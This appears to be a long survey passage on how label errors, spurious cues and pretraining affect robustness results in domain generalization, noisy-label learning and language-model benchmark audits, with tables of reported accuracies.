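
| Selection rule | Standard training | Best specialized method | Colored MNIST, standard | Colored MNIST, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
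| Test-domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialized method beat standard training by as much as a point on average, whichever model-selection rule the researchers used. On Colored MNIST, though, IRM trailed standard training by 0.2 points under training-domain validation and led it by 11.7 under test-domain validation.

The reason is that Colored MNIST contains a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in some domains but not in others. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. The dataset's makers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Its color agrees with the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third. Suppose the third domain is the test domain, and a researcher has to choose between two models:

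| | Validation on the training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses color | 85% | 10% |
| Model that uses shape | 75% | 75% |

Training-domain validation selects the color model, and so does leave-one-domain-out validation, because color also works in whichever training domain is held out. Only test-domain validation selects the shape model. A method may therefore produce the right model even though the selection rule doesn't select it. When either of the other two domains is used for testing, color is unreliable in the training data and models have to use shape. The average over the three test domains is then (10 + 75 + 75)/3, or 53%, close to the 52% that all nine methods scored under training-domain validation.

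This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings. Choosing settings by different rules for different methods can also create a false gain. If a researcher tuned IRM on the test domain and standard training on the training domains, IRM would lead by 2.2 points on average (69.2% against 67.0%). With training-domain validation for both, IRM is 1 point behind.

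IRM's success on Colored MNIST did not carry over either. Under test-domain validation, it averaged 1.8 points worse than standard training on the other six datasets.

DomainBed's version of standard training also beat the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2 points. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that the gains reported before DomainBed came largely from inconsistent evaluation. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had used a larger network and stronger augmentation than most earlier papers, and they cautioned that the older methods might also improve with these.

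Wiles and colleagues largely agree with DomainBed about specialized methods, which they found offered limited improvement and were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation. They presented their results, in contrast to DomainBed's, as evidence of progress over standard training. But most of their gains came from pretraining and augmentation, which DomainBed gives to every method on its photographic datasets, including standard training.

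### How much of the gain comes from pretraining?

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, object that DomainBed's networks had already trained on ImageNet, which resembles many of the test domains. They compared training a whole pretrained network with training only its last layer, leaving the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer did better (67.9% against 65.5%), so learning more from the training domains reduced accuracy. On the sketches in PACS, which look nothing like ImageNet, training only the last layer did far worse (45.9% against 77.1%).

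They therefore recommend pretraining on images without labels, and testing each trained model on several domains at once, which makes it harder to tune a method to one of them. Under the new rules, a method called RSC rose from seventh to second of ten, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. Differences from standard training are more informative than ranks, however. These are averages over five datasets:

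| Method | Pretraining with labels | Pretraining without labels, ResNet-50 | Pretraining without labels, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +3.3 points | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

With the vision transformer, a newer type of network, the methods ranked second to seventh are within 0.4 points of one another, so RSC's second place there means little. But SWAD, which averages a network's weights over a stretch of training, came first in every comparison. DomainBed's first version did not include SWAD, so the conclusion that nothing beats standard training now needs qualification.

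Pretraining can also reverse a comparison in ordinary image classification. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, tested a network designed to handle rotated images. Trained from scratch, it beat an ordinary network by 10.26 points on average across nine datasets. After both were pretrained on ImageNet, it was 2.84 points behind.

### Hard images or wrong labels?

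Recent domain generalization methods often start from CLIP, which makes it even less clear what they add. Teterwak and colleagues split five of DomainBed's datasets by how well CLIP, before further training, matched each image to its label. They measured the match as the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the label text.

To separate hard images from wrong labels, the researchers divided the scores below 0.2 into four ranges and checked up to 100 random images per dataset in each. They decided that too many labels were wrong below 0.15 and removed every image under that score:

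| Dataset | Images removed for low scores | Wrong labels, scores 0.10 to 0.15 | Wrong labels, scores 0.15 to 0.20 (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 7.64% | 33% | 11% |
| VLCS | 12.41% | 9% | 3% |
| PACS | 3.05% | 5% | 0% |
| Office-Home | 0.92% | 28% | 12% |
| Terra Incognita | 0.22% | 34% | 23% |

Judging by the sizes of the datasets, they removed about 47,000 images, or 7% of the total, nearly all of them from DomainNet. Many had correct labels. In VLCS, at most a third of the checked labels were wrong in any range, so roughly two thirds or more of the images removed there were probably labeled correctly. Discarding hard images along with mislabeled ones makes the remaining set easier than it should be, while the wrong labels that remain just above the cutoff make it harder.

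The researchers also removed the few images with scores above 0.4, which often contained text naming the object. They then split the rest at 0.21. These are average accuracies over the five datasets, for methods that all start from the same open version of CLIP:

| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Standard training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
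| MIRO and MPA combined (both 2022) | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood (2023) | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what CLIP has already learned. The large difference between the two columns supports this, but the methods do help on poorly matched images, where CLIPood beats standard training by 10 points. It also beats every other single method tested there by at least 3 points, and only the combination of two older methods equals it. That combination is within 0.6 points of CLIPood on well-matched images, so CLIPood improves on it little or not at all on either group.

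Much of the remaining weakness comes from one dataset. On poorly matched images from Terra Incognita, CLIPood scores 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for a model that also trained on the test location. On the other four datasets, the average difference is 7.6 points (66.4% against 74.0%). The failure on Terra Incognita is mostly real. The dataset also has the most label errors just above the cutoff, but an error rate of about 23% can't explain an accuracy of 20%, particularly when another model reaches 83% on the same kind of images.

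Wrong labels matter more for DomainNet. If 11% of the labels are wrong, they could account for about a sixth of CLIPood's 66% error rate on the poorly matched images. Since the model trained on the test domain gets only 48.8% right, many of these images are probably ambiguous or hard for other reasons.

The split also resembles a failure screen, since it tests CLIP-based models on images selected because CLIP matched them poorly. To check whether these images are also hard for other models, the researchers tested DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. On PACS, DINOv2 scored 97.1% on the well-matched images and 85.0% on the others, while CLIP scored 98.1% and 87.8% with the same training method. The poorly matched images are therefore harder for both models, although mislabeled images would produce the same pattern.

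### Can these benchmarks detect reliance on spurious cues?

Researchers designed many domain generalization methods to stop models from relying on spurious cues. Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a benchmark on which original and shifted accuracy rise together can't test this. A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose that a valid feature gives the right answer for 75% of images on both test sets. A spurious cue gives the right answer for 85% of the original images and a share *q* of the shifted ones. If a model uses the cue for a share λ of images and the valid feature for the rest,

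original accuracy = 75% × (1 − λ) + 85% × λ

shifted accuracy = 75% × (1 − λ) + *q* × λ

More use of the cue always raises original accuracy. It lowers shifted accuracy only if *q* is below 75%:

| Use of the cue | Original test set | Mild shift (*q* = 80%) | Reversed cue (*q* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the time | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Always | 85% | 80% | 10% |

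Under the mild shift, the model that always uses the cue ranks first on both test sets, so a method that removed the cue would look like a failure. A benchmark can detect reliance on the cue only if the shift is strong enough that the cue does worse than the valid feature.

Most of DomainBed probably lacks such a shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that, except in Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for spurious correlations, describes DomainBed similarly. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out that accuracy on a new style can fall because familiar features are missing, even if the model never relied on a misleading one.

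Even with a reversed cue, the choice of domains affects the result. In one experiment, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When color in the new domain agreed with the label about 70% of the time, in the same direction as in most other domains, accuracy on the reversed domain remained far below the median. When the new domain was also reversed, the difference was much smaller. An average over domains can hide low accuracy on one of them, so a paper should also report accuracy on the worst domain.

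The argument has limits. Original and shifted accuracy can also rise together because a dataset has no important spurious cue, and such a dataset may still be a good test of unfamiliar styles. Someone who expects only mild shifts may be right to prefer a model that uses a spurious cue, since it makes fewer errors under those shifts. The trend also depends on the training data. Sanyal and colleagues showed that noise in that data can turn the trend negative.

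DomainBed's results on its other six datasets are therefore weak evidence about whether specialized methods can remove spurious cues. These methods gain more over standard training in tests with strong cues, but not much more. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports significant gains over standard training only when the correlation was extreme, and even then accuracy stayed well below that of a model trained without the cue. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested a version of Colored MNIST in which IRM led standard training by 3 points with 500 training images but only 1 point with 2,000.

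### Gains and label quality compared

The table below lists the main results. "Unmeasured" means no published measurement is known. Gains are in percentage points over standard training unless the table gives another comparison. They are not directly comparable between rows.

| Benchmark | Kind of shift | Known label error rate | Reported gain | Did it hold elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Artificial noise, blur and weather | About 12%, inherited from ImageNet | About 19, DeepAugment and AugMix | Yes on real blur and ImageNet-R; augmentation did little for storefronts in France |
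| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, similar collection | 11.9% | 1.1 to 2.1 of effective robustness, the best models with more training data | Unevenly; up to 29.1 on ImageNet-R, where the extra data may include renditions |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, toys and other renditions | Unmeasured by people; weak estimate of 1.5% | 10.7, DeepAugment and AugMix | Yes on real blur; augmentation did little for clothing photos |
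| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong | About 10% (5% to 16%) | At least 8 per extra point on ImageNet, for models better than ResNet-50 | No; progress is much slower on test sets without a failure screen |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions | Unmeasured by people; weak estimate of 2.3% | 30, CLIP over an equally accurate ResNet-50 | Yes on ImageNet-Sketch; smaller on ImageNetV2 |
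| Street View storefronts | New country | Unmeasured | 1.3, AugMix | Unmeasured for this gain |
| Colored MNIST | Reversed spurious cue | 25%, by design | 11.7, IRM with test-domain validation | No; 1.8 worse on DomainBed's other datasets |
| PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++ | New styles, sources or backgrounds | Unmeasured overall | 3.3, SWAD | Yes with other pretraining (2.0 to 3.3); unmeasured on ImageNet's shifted test sets |
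| Poorly matched DomainBed images | Images that CLIP matches badly to their labels | 0% to 23% in samples with scores of 0.15 to 0.20 | 10.1, CLIPood | Yes on well-matched images (13.6) |

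## What do noisy training labels do to robustness results?

A large network can memorize the wrong labels it trains on, which lowers its accuracy on new images. Many methods are designed to prevent this, and some domain generalization methods do so as a side effect. So it can be unclear whether a method handles distribution shift or bad training labels. IRM's lead on Colored MNIST is an example, because a quarter of the labels there are deliberately wrong.

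### How researchers build noisy training sets

Benchmarks for learning from noisy labels pair a training set that contains wrong labels with a test set whose labels should be correct. The wrong labels come from random flips, human mistakes or web searches.

To study random flips, researchers usually change a chosen share of the labels in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training images. Symmetric noise makes a wrong label equally likely to be any other class, while asymmetric noise changes labels from one class to a particular other class, such as "truck" to "automobile".

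Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected human mistakes by paying Mechanical Turk workers to relabel existing training pictures. In CIFAR-10N, three workers labeled each picture. About 18% of individual labels and 9% of majority labels are wrong. A "worst" version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, which raises the share to 40%. The mistakes are real, but no annotation project would collect them at that rate. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per picture, and 40% of these differ from the official label. Some of these differences are not mistakes. For example, workers tended to answer "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish.

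Clothing1M contains a million web photos of clothes in 14 classes, and an estimated 38% of its labels are wrong. WebVision contains about 2.4 million images collected by searching Google and Flickr for ImageNet's class names, and its error rate is unknown. For *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people checked 212,588 web images. To control the error rate, the paper replaces a chosen share of two clean training sets with images that the web search had put in the wrong class. Many of these images show something outside all the classes.

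### Do gains under random flips hold for real mistakes?

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) compares loss functions, the formulas that determine how strongly training penalizes each answer. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalizes confident disagreement with a label very heavily, which pushes the network to fit wrong labels too. Robust losses limit this effect. The table shows results for a new robust loss called BEF, except for the CIFAR-100N score, which is for a closely related loss, BQF. The label error rates for the CIFAR test sets are the lower bounds that Northcutt and colleagues estimated.

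| Training labels | Wrong training labels | Standard training | Robust loss | Gain | Wrong test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric flips | 40% | 58.1% | 87.5% | 29.4 | At least 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 61.8% | 82.0% | 20.1 | At least 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric flips | 40% | 40.0% | 64.6% | 24.6 | At least 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 49.7% | 59.8% | 10.1 | At least 5.9% |
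| WebVision, 50 classes, tested on ImageNet | Unknown | 61.4% | 68.6% | 7.3 | About 12% across all classes |
| Clothing1M | About 38% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 2.0 | Unmeasured |

The gains are largest with random label flips, smaller with human mistakes and smallest with web labels, but they are positive in all three cases. A gain smaller than the test set's error rate can still be real. Wrong test labels can change a gain by at most twice the error rate, according to the earlier formula, *e*(*h* − *w*). That is about 1 point on CIFAR-10, so the gains there are real.

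On CIFAR-100, label errors could create a gap of up to about 12 points, but only if one model repeated every wrong label and the other named the valid class every time. The 10-point gain is therefore probably mostly real. An older robust loss, GCE, gained only 1.9 points on CIFAR-100N and 1.1 on Clothing1M, and label errors could produce gains that small. The WebVision comparison needs extra caution because its 50 classes are all animals, which are poorly labeled even in the relabeled versions of ImageNet.

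Although symmetric flips can overstate how much a method helps with human labels, random flips between similar classes can understate it. Wei and colleagues generated artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes as the human ones. The two sets differed only in which pictures were mislabeled, since people make more mistakes on ambiguous ones. On the "worst" labels, standard training scored 77.7% with the human mistakes and 9 points more with the artificial ones. DivideMix, a method that treats suspicious examples as unlabeled, scored about 93% with both, so its gain over standard training was 14.9 points with the human mistakes and about 6 with the artificial ones.

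DivideMix also led by 2.5 points when the training labels were correct, probably because it uses two networks and blends training images. So about 12 points of its 14.9-point lead with noisy labels depended on the noise.

The size of a gain also depends on when training stops. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a gain of 6.7 points on CIFAR-100N, from 55.5% to 62.2%, with each method measured at its most accurate point during training. Standard training scored 49.7% in the 2026 comparison, with the same type of network. Stopping at the best point especially helps standard training, because the model is often most accurate before it memorizes the wrong labels. But finding that point requires clean labels, which a user with noisy data may not have.

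The strongest evidence on web labels comes from Jiang and colleagues. With half of the training labels wrong, their method, MentorMix, gained 16.3 points when the errors were random flips but 2.4 when they came from the web. Web errors had reduced accuracy less to begin with, perhaps because mislabeled web images often resemble correctly labeled ones. The test images came from ImageNet's validation set, so label errors in that set could account for much of a 2-point gain.

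The ranking of methods also changed with the type of noise. On photographs of cars, MentorMix beat dropout, a simple technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, by 4.9 points under random label flips but trailed it by 0.5 points under web noise. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) likewise reports that several methods do well under artificial noise but worse on Animal-10N, a set of animal photos with about 8% wrong labels from human annotators.

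### How memorized labels can reverse the usual trend

Sanyal and colleagues explain how noisy training labels can make shifted accuracy fall as original accuracy rises. They distinguish signal features, which determine the correct label, from nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. The reversal happens in steps:

1. Some training labels are wrong, and the model trains until it fits all of them.
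2. The signal can't explain the wrong labels, so the model memorizes them by giving weight to nuisance features.
3. More training data improves the model's use of the signal, which raises original accuracy. But more data also brings more wrong labels to memorize, so the model uses more nuisance features.
4. A shift changes the nuisance features. If the changes push against the model's weights, many small effects add up and reverse correct answers.

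Their theorem covers a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and answers according to the sign of the total. Suppose it uses *k* nuisance features, with weights between τ and *M* in size. The shift must push against these weights by at least γ per unit of weight on average, and the original total must be small enough for the push to overturn it. If *C* is the largest original total and σ measures how much the shift varies, then

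chance that the shift reverses a positive answer ≥ 1 − exp(−*k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)²/(2σ²*M*²))

For example, suppose each nuisance weight is 0.1, the push is 0.25 and the original total is 2. With 40 nuisance features, the shift lowers the total by 40 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1 on average, to 1, and the answer stays correct. With 120 features, it lowers the total by 3 on average, to −1, and the answer becomes wrong.

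Sanyal and colleagues first simulated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20% of the training labels. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on the original distribution and fell on the shifted one. Without flipped labels, both rose. But they had built the shift from each trained model's own weights, so it always moved the data in a direction that harmed that model. When they made the shift nearly perpendicular to the weights, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do.

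Their other experiments used shifts that did not depend on the model. On a version of Colored MNIST, the trend between original and shifted accuracy was positive at low noise levels and negative at high ones. They also trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which 90% of the training examples followed a fixed pairing of region and class. With half of the labels wrong and fully memorized, models with higher original accuracy did worse on later images. The trend was positive when there was no noise. It was also positive, but weaker, when training stopped before the models had memorized everything. With noise but without the region pairing, original and shifted accuracy were almost unrelated.

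The reversal therefore requires heavy noise, memorization and features that can mislead the model after a shift. ImageNet's training labels are probably wrong about as often as its validation labels, yet ImageNet models with higher accuracy on the original test set still tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data, so ordinary label noise doesn't seem to be enough to reverse the trend.

### Why noise makes spurious cues more attractive

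Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, ask whether resistance to label noise explains when domain generalization methods beat standard training. Their argument is based on how many examples a model has to memorize.

Take *n* training examples with two classes. A spurious cue agrees with the true label for a share *c* of them, and a share η of the labels are flipped. A model that uses the valid feature has to memorize only the *n*η flipped examples. A model that uses the cue has to memorize every example whose given label contradicts the cue. Either the cue is right and the label flipped, or the cue is wrong and the label correct. The extra number to memorize is

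*n*[*c*η + (1 − *c*)(1 − η)] − *n*η = *n*(1 − *c*)(1 − 2η)

With 1,000 examples and a cue that is right 90% of the time, this gives:

| Flipped labels | To memorize with the valid feature | To memorize with the cue | Extra with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

Standard training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. A simple cue, such as color, needs smaller weights than a complex feature, such as shape, but each memorized example adds weight. Label noise reduces the extra weight that comes from relying on the cue, so with enough noise, the solution that uses the cue has the smaller weights overall.

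More data increases the disadvantage of using the cue, because the difference is proportional to *n*. In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data did reduce errors on examples where the cue misleads, but it hurt in the simulation by Sanyal and colleagues. The shift in Qiao and Low's simulation changes how often the cue is right, while the shift in the other simulation works against whatever nuisance features the model used for memorizing.

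IRM and a related method, V-REx, make it harder for a network to memorize training examples. IRM's penalty can reverse the training signal once the network becomes too confident about an example. On Colored MNIST, standard training was competitive with both methods when there was almost no label noise, but fell further behind as noise increased. IRM's lead in DomainBed may therefore depend on the labels that Colored MNIST's creators flipped on purpose.

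The advantage did not carry over reliably to real photographs. Waterbirds shows land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and CelebA tests recognition of blond hair, which is rarer among men. The scores are accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as water birds on land. In the versions marked with a plus, there are two training domains and each contains all the groups, while in the others each group is its own domain.

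| Dataset | Standard, no added noise | Standard, 10% flipped | V-REx's lead, no added noise | V-REx's lead, 10% flipped | IRM's lead, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | −3.2 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | +2.2 | +4.5 | −3.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | +0.7 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | +1.2 | −2.9 | −3.8 |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered standard training's scores by 6 to 25 points, so noise clearly matters for these groups. It improved V-REx's relative position on two datasets and worsened it on the other two, while IRM trailed on all four. On four of DomainBed's photographic datasets, noise lowered the methods' scores by similar amounts, and IRM and V-REx rarely matched standard training. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorize less. Spurious cues in real data may also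 be no easier to learn than the valid features.

### Why methods confuse unfamiliar images with wrong labels

*Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025) explains why combining a label-noise method with a domain generalization method often fails. Noise methods usually look for examples with labels to which the model assigns a low probability, but a correctly labeled image from an unfamiliar domain can also have a low-probability label. A noise method would drop or relabel such an image, although the model may need it to generalize.

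One experiment used rotated digits, 30% of which had their labels switched between similar-looking pairs. It measured how far each example's features were from the average for its class and domain. The distances for examples of another class overlapped considerably with those for examples from another domain. More than 20% of the examples that determine the boundary between classes lay in this overlap, so discarding doubtful examples would remove important ones.

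The same confusion occurs in photographs. On VLCS, a noise method called UNICON selected most of its supposedly clean examples from one source, LabelMe, and treated most images from another, SUN09, as mislabeled. The domain generalization methods SAGM and SWAD together scored 87.7% on new domains, and adding UNICON lowered this to 82.8%, below the 84.0% that UNICON scored alone. But SWAD combined with another noise method, ELR, scored 87.9%, compared with 86.2% for SWAD alone and 82.3% for ELR alone.

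Wang and colleagues propose DL4ND, a method that compares images across domains. After brief training, it averages the features of the least surprising examples for each class and domain. It then gives each surprising example the class of the nearest average from a different domain. A photo of one animal may match the colors of another animal's photos, but it is less likely to match that animal's sketches.

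Adding DL4ND to domain generalization methods changed accuracy on new domains by −0.3 to +5.8 points on three datasets with natural label errors. On Office-Home with 60% of labels randomly flipped, it added 9 to 12 points, so artificial noise again produced the larger gains. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) report that treating suspicious examples as unlabeled added 2 points on PACS with 25% of labels flipped.

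### How to separate the two kinds of robustness

If a method resists wrong training labels, it can score higher on a shifted test set without handling the shift any better. To find out, a researcher can train the method and standard training twice on the same images, once with noisy labels and once with clean ones. Each model then takes the original and the shifted test, both with checked labels. On the shifted test,

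part of the gain that depends on noise = gain with noisy labels − gain with clean labels

V-REx led by 2.0 points on Waterbirds+ with flipped labels but trailed by 3.2 points without added noise. This 5.2-point change depended on the noise, so the lead is not evidence of robustness to a distribution shift.

Wang and colleagues' results cover most of such an experiment. The results are gains over standard training, measured with either no added noise or 40% asymmetric label flips. ERM++ is an improved version of standard training.

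| Dataset and method | Original domains, no added noise | New domain, no added noise | Original domains, 40% flips | New domain, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ERM++ | +4.5 | +6.1 | +5.3 | +5.7 |
| Office-Home, DL4ND | Not reported | Not reported | +10.6 | +7.5 |
| Terra Incognita, SAGM | +2.6 | +5.0 | +3.4 | −2.9 |
| Terra Incognita, DL4ND | Not reported | Not reported | +3.3 | +3.4 |

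ERM++ gained about as much with clean labels as with noisy ones, so its gain on Office-Home does not depend on noise. SAGM's 5-point gain at new camera locations became a loss when the training labels were noisy. DL4ND helped at least as much on Office-Home's original domains as on the new one, as expected of a method that repairs training labels. Its effect on the shift is unknown without the clean-label runs.

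Randomly flipped labels are a poor substitute for real labeling mistakes, so CIFAR-10N would suit this experiment better. It has both official and human labels for the same training images, and researchers have collected a second CIFAR-10 test set that can serve as the shifted one. Because memorization depends on training length, each method should be trained both to completion and with early stopping, using the same stopping rule for every method. If a method's lead on the shifted images disappears with clean training labels, it reflects robustness to noise. Any remaining lead counts as robustness to the shift only if it exceeds what the model's accuracy on the original test set predicts.

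## Do the same errors distort robustness tests of language models and agents?

Label errors also distort robustness tests of language models and agents, but not always in the same direction. A wrong answer key usually makes a language model look worse than it is, as wrong labels do with image classifiers. With agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools, a faulty automatic checker can pass failed runs and make the agent look better than it is. In 2024, researchers reported a large drop in performance as evidence against machine reasoning, but the drop nearly vanished after an audit of the questions. Another drop, on well-known competition problems, has remained after such checks.

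### What counts as a shifted test set?

Language models learn from so much web text that outsiders can rarely tell which questions resemble their training data. Researchers therefore usually compare a public test with new questions of the same kind or with altered versions of its questions. Some instead study how real users' prompts change.

ImageNetV2 inspired GSM1k, the best-known set of new questions for testing language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced its 1,205 problems, which people wrote to resemble those in GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school math problems. The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. The new problems don't seem to be harder, since people solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15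 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) instead turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Accuracy fell across 25 models. In another version, the paper added a clause with an irrelevant number, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The paper concluded that the models match patterns rather than reason.

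In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues wrote two new versions of each of 279 competition problems. The original solution method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. The hard versions require more advanced mathematics, so the lower score on them reflects both the added difficulty and any weakness in adapting to a change.

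Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied natural changes in what people ask, using real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They made 192 comparisons across months, user groups and places. Each compared a small model trained on prompts like those in the test with one trained on prompts from a different month, user group or place. GPT-4o judged which answered better, and the model trained on different prompts lost 73% of the time on average.

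That figure comes from comparisons judged by GPT-4o rather than from an answer key, so it doesn't measure a drop in accuracy. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin. The small models also learned from the recorded answers, which may have differed between groups along with the prompts. The result is good evidence that training on the target users' conversations helps a small model, but weak evidence of how much performance leading models lose.

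### How can altering a question break its answer key?

An altered question needs either a new answer or a good reason to keep the old one. Documented failures include these:

- **A changed word makes the question meaningless.** SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that workers made unanswerable on purpose. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, traced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" to a worker who had replaced "is" with "isn't".
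- **An inserted word becomes a possible answer.** *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports that city names inserted into multiple-choice tests sometimes became plausible answers, especially to questions about locations.
- **An "irrelevant" clause matters.** *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, used 945 questions with added clauses. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant. One of the others stated that three of a basketball player's shots had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes the total.
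- **The computed answer doesn't fit the wording.** For *VeRA* (2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 write harder versions of competition problems, together with programs to compute the answers. Experts accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 at first. Some of the others had two possible readings, while the program computed the answer to one. Repairs raised the number of usable problems to 2,187.

If all the rejected problems in the last case had wrong answer keys, the formula for random label errors implies that those errors alone would lower a 90% accurate model's score by about 22 points. Some of the problems were rejected only because they were too easy, so the real loss would be smaller.

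A test can also be more sensitive to such faults than it needs to be. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a rule under which a model's success on a problem counts as "spurious" if accuracy falls by at least 25 points on any of seven kinds of rewrite. Bad answer keys in one kind of rewrite are therefore enough to make a success count as spurious.

Sometimes the intended alteration never reaches the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) found that none of the formatting changes to two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and BBQ, reached the prompts used for scoring, so any model would have appeared perfectly robust to them.

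### What changed after audits of the questions?

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks in early 2025. They gave each question to several models and checked it for errors if at least one model got it wrong. In the fourteen text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to another 26. They estimated that 5% of GSM8K questions were faulty, about the same share that leading models still got wrong.

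On most of the benchmarks, such faults caused more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the rest were real mistakes. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

The drop on altered questions shrank most in the test with irrelevant clauses. *GSM-Symbolic* never released those questions, so the 2026 rerun used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any audit, the drop was almost the same as in the original paper. On the 117 questions that passed GPT-5.5's audit, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Better models can't explain the difference, because the rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* appeared.

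This is strong evidence against the original conclusion, but it doesn't prove that irrelevant clauses do no harm. With 117 questions, the test could miss a drop of a few points. Both auditors were language models, and a clause that confuses an auditor may also confuse the models under test, so the audit may have removed some fair but difficult questions. The second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and there was still no clear drop.

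The evidence on changed names and numbers is more mixed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models without treating the 50 versions of each problem as independent. Only 8 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. But a nonsignificant drop can still be real, particularly when the original set has 100 questions, which gives a score of 90% a margin of error of about 6 points.

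They also found that the altered questions contain larger numbers than the originals. After they corrected for this, 4 of the 8 changes were no longer significant. *GSM-Symbolic* had argued that arithmetic was an unlikely explanation, because versions with extra steps had numbers of similar length but much larger drops. That argument applies to the versions with extra steps, but larger numbers could still contribute to the smaller drop in the basic version.

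This kind of drop has disappeared for newer models. Cheng and colleagues gave 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, new versions of all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Average accuracy was 94.9% on the originals and 95.2% on the new versions.

### When the answer key limits what a test can measure

Harder benchmarks have many errors too. *OptiMind* (2025) reports that experts found errors in 50% of the test questions in IndustryOR and 41% of those in OptMATH, two benchmarks in which models turn practical problems into mathematical ones.

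In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine the failures of GPT-5.6-Sol. On three benchmarks based on public exercises, 148 of 152 audited failures were due to faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

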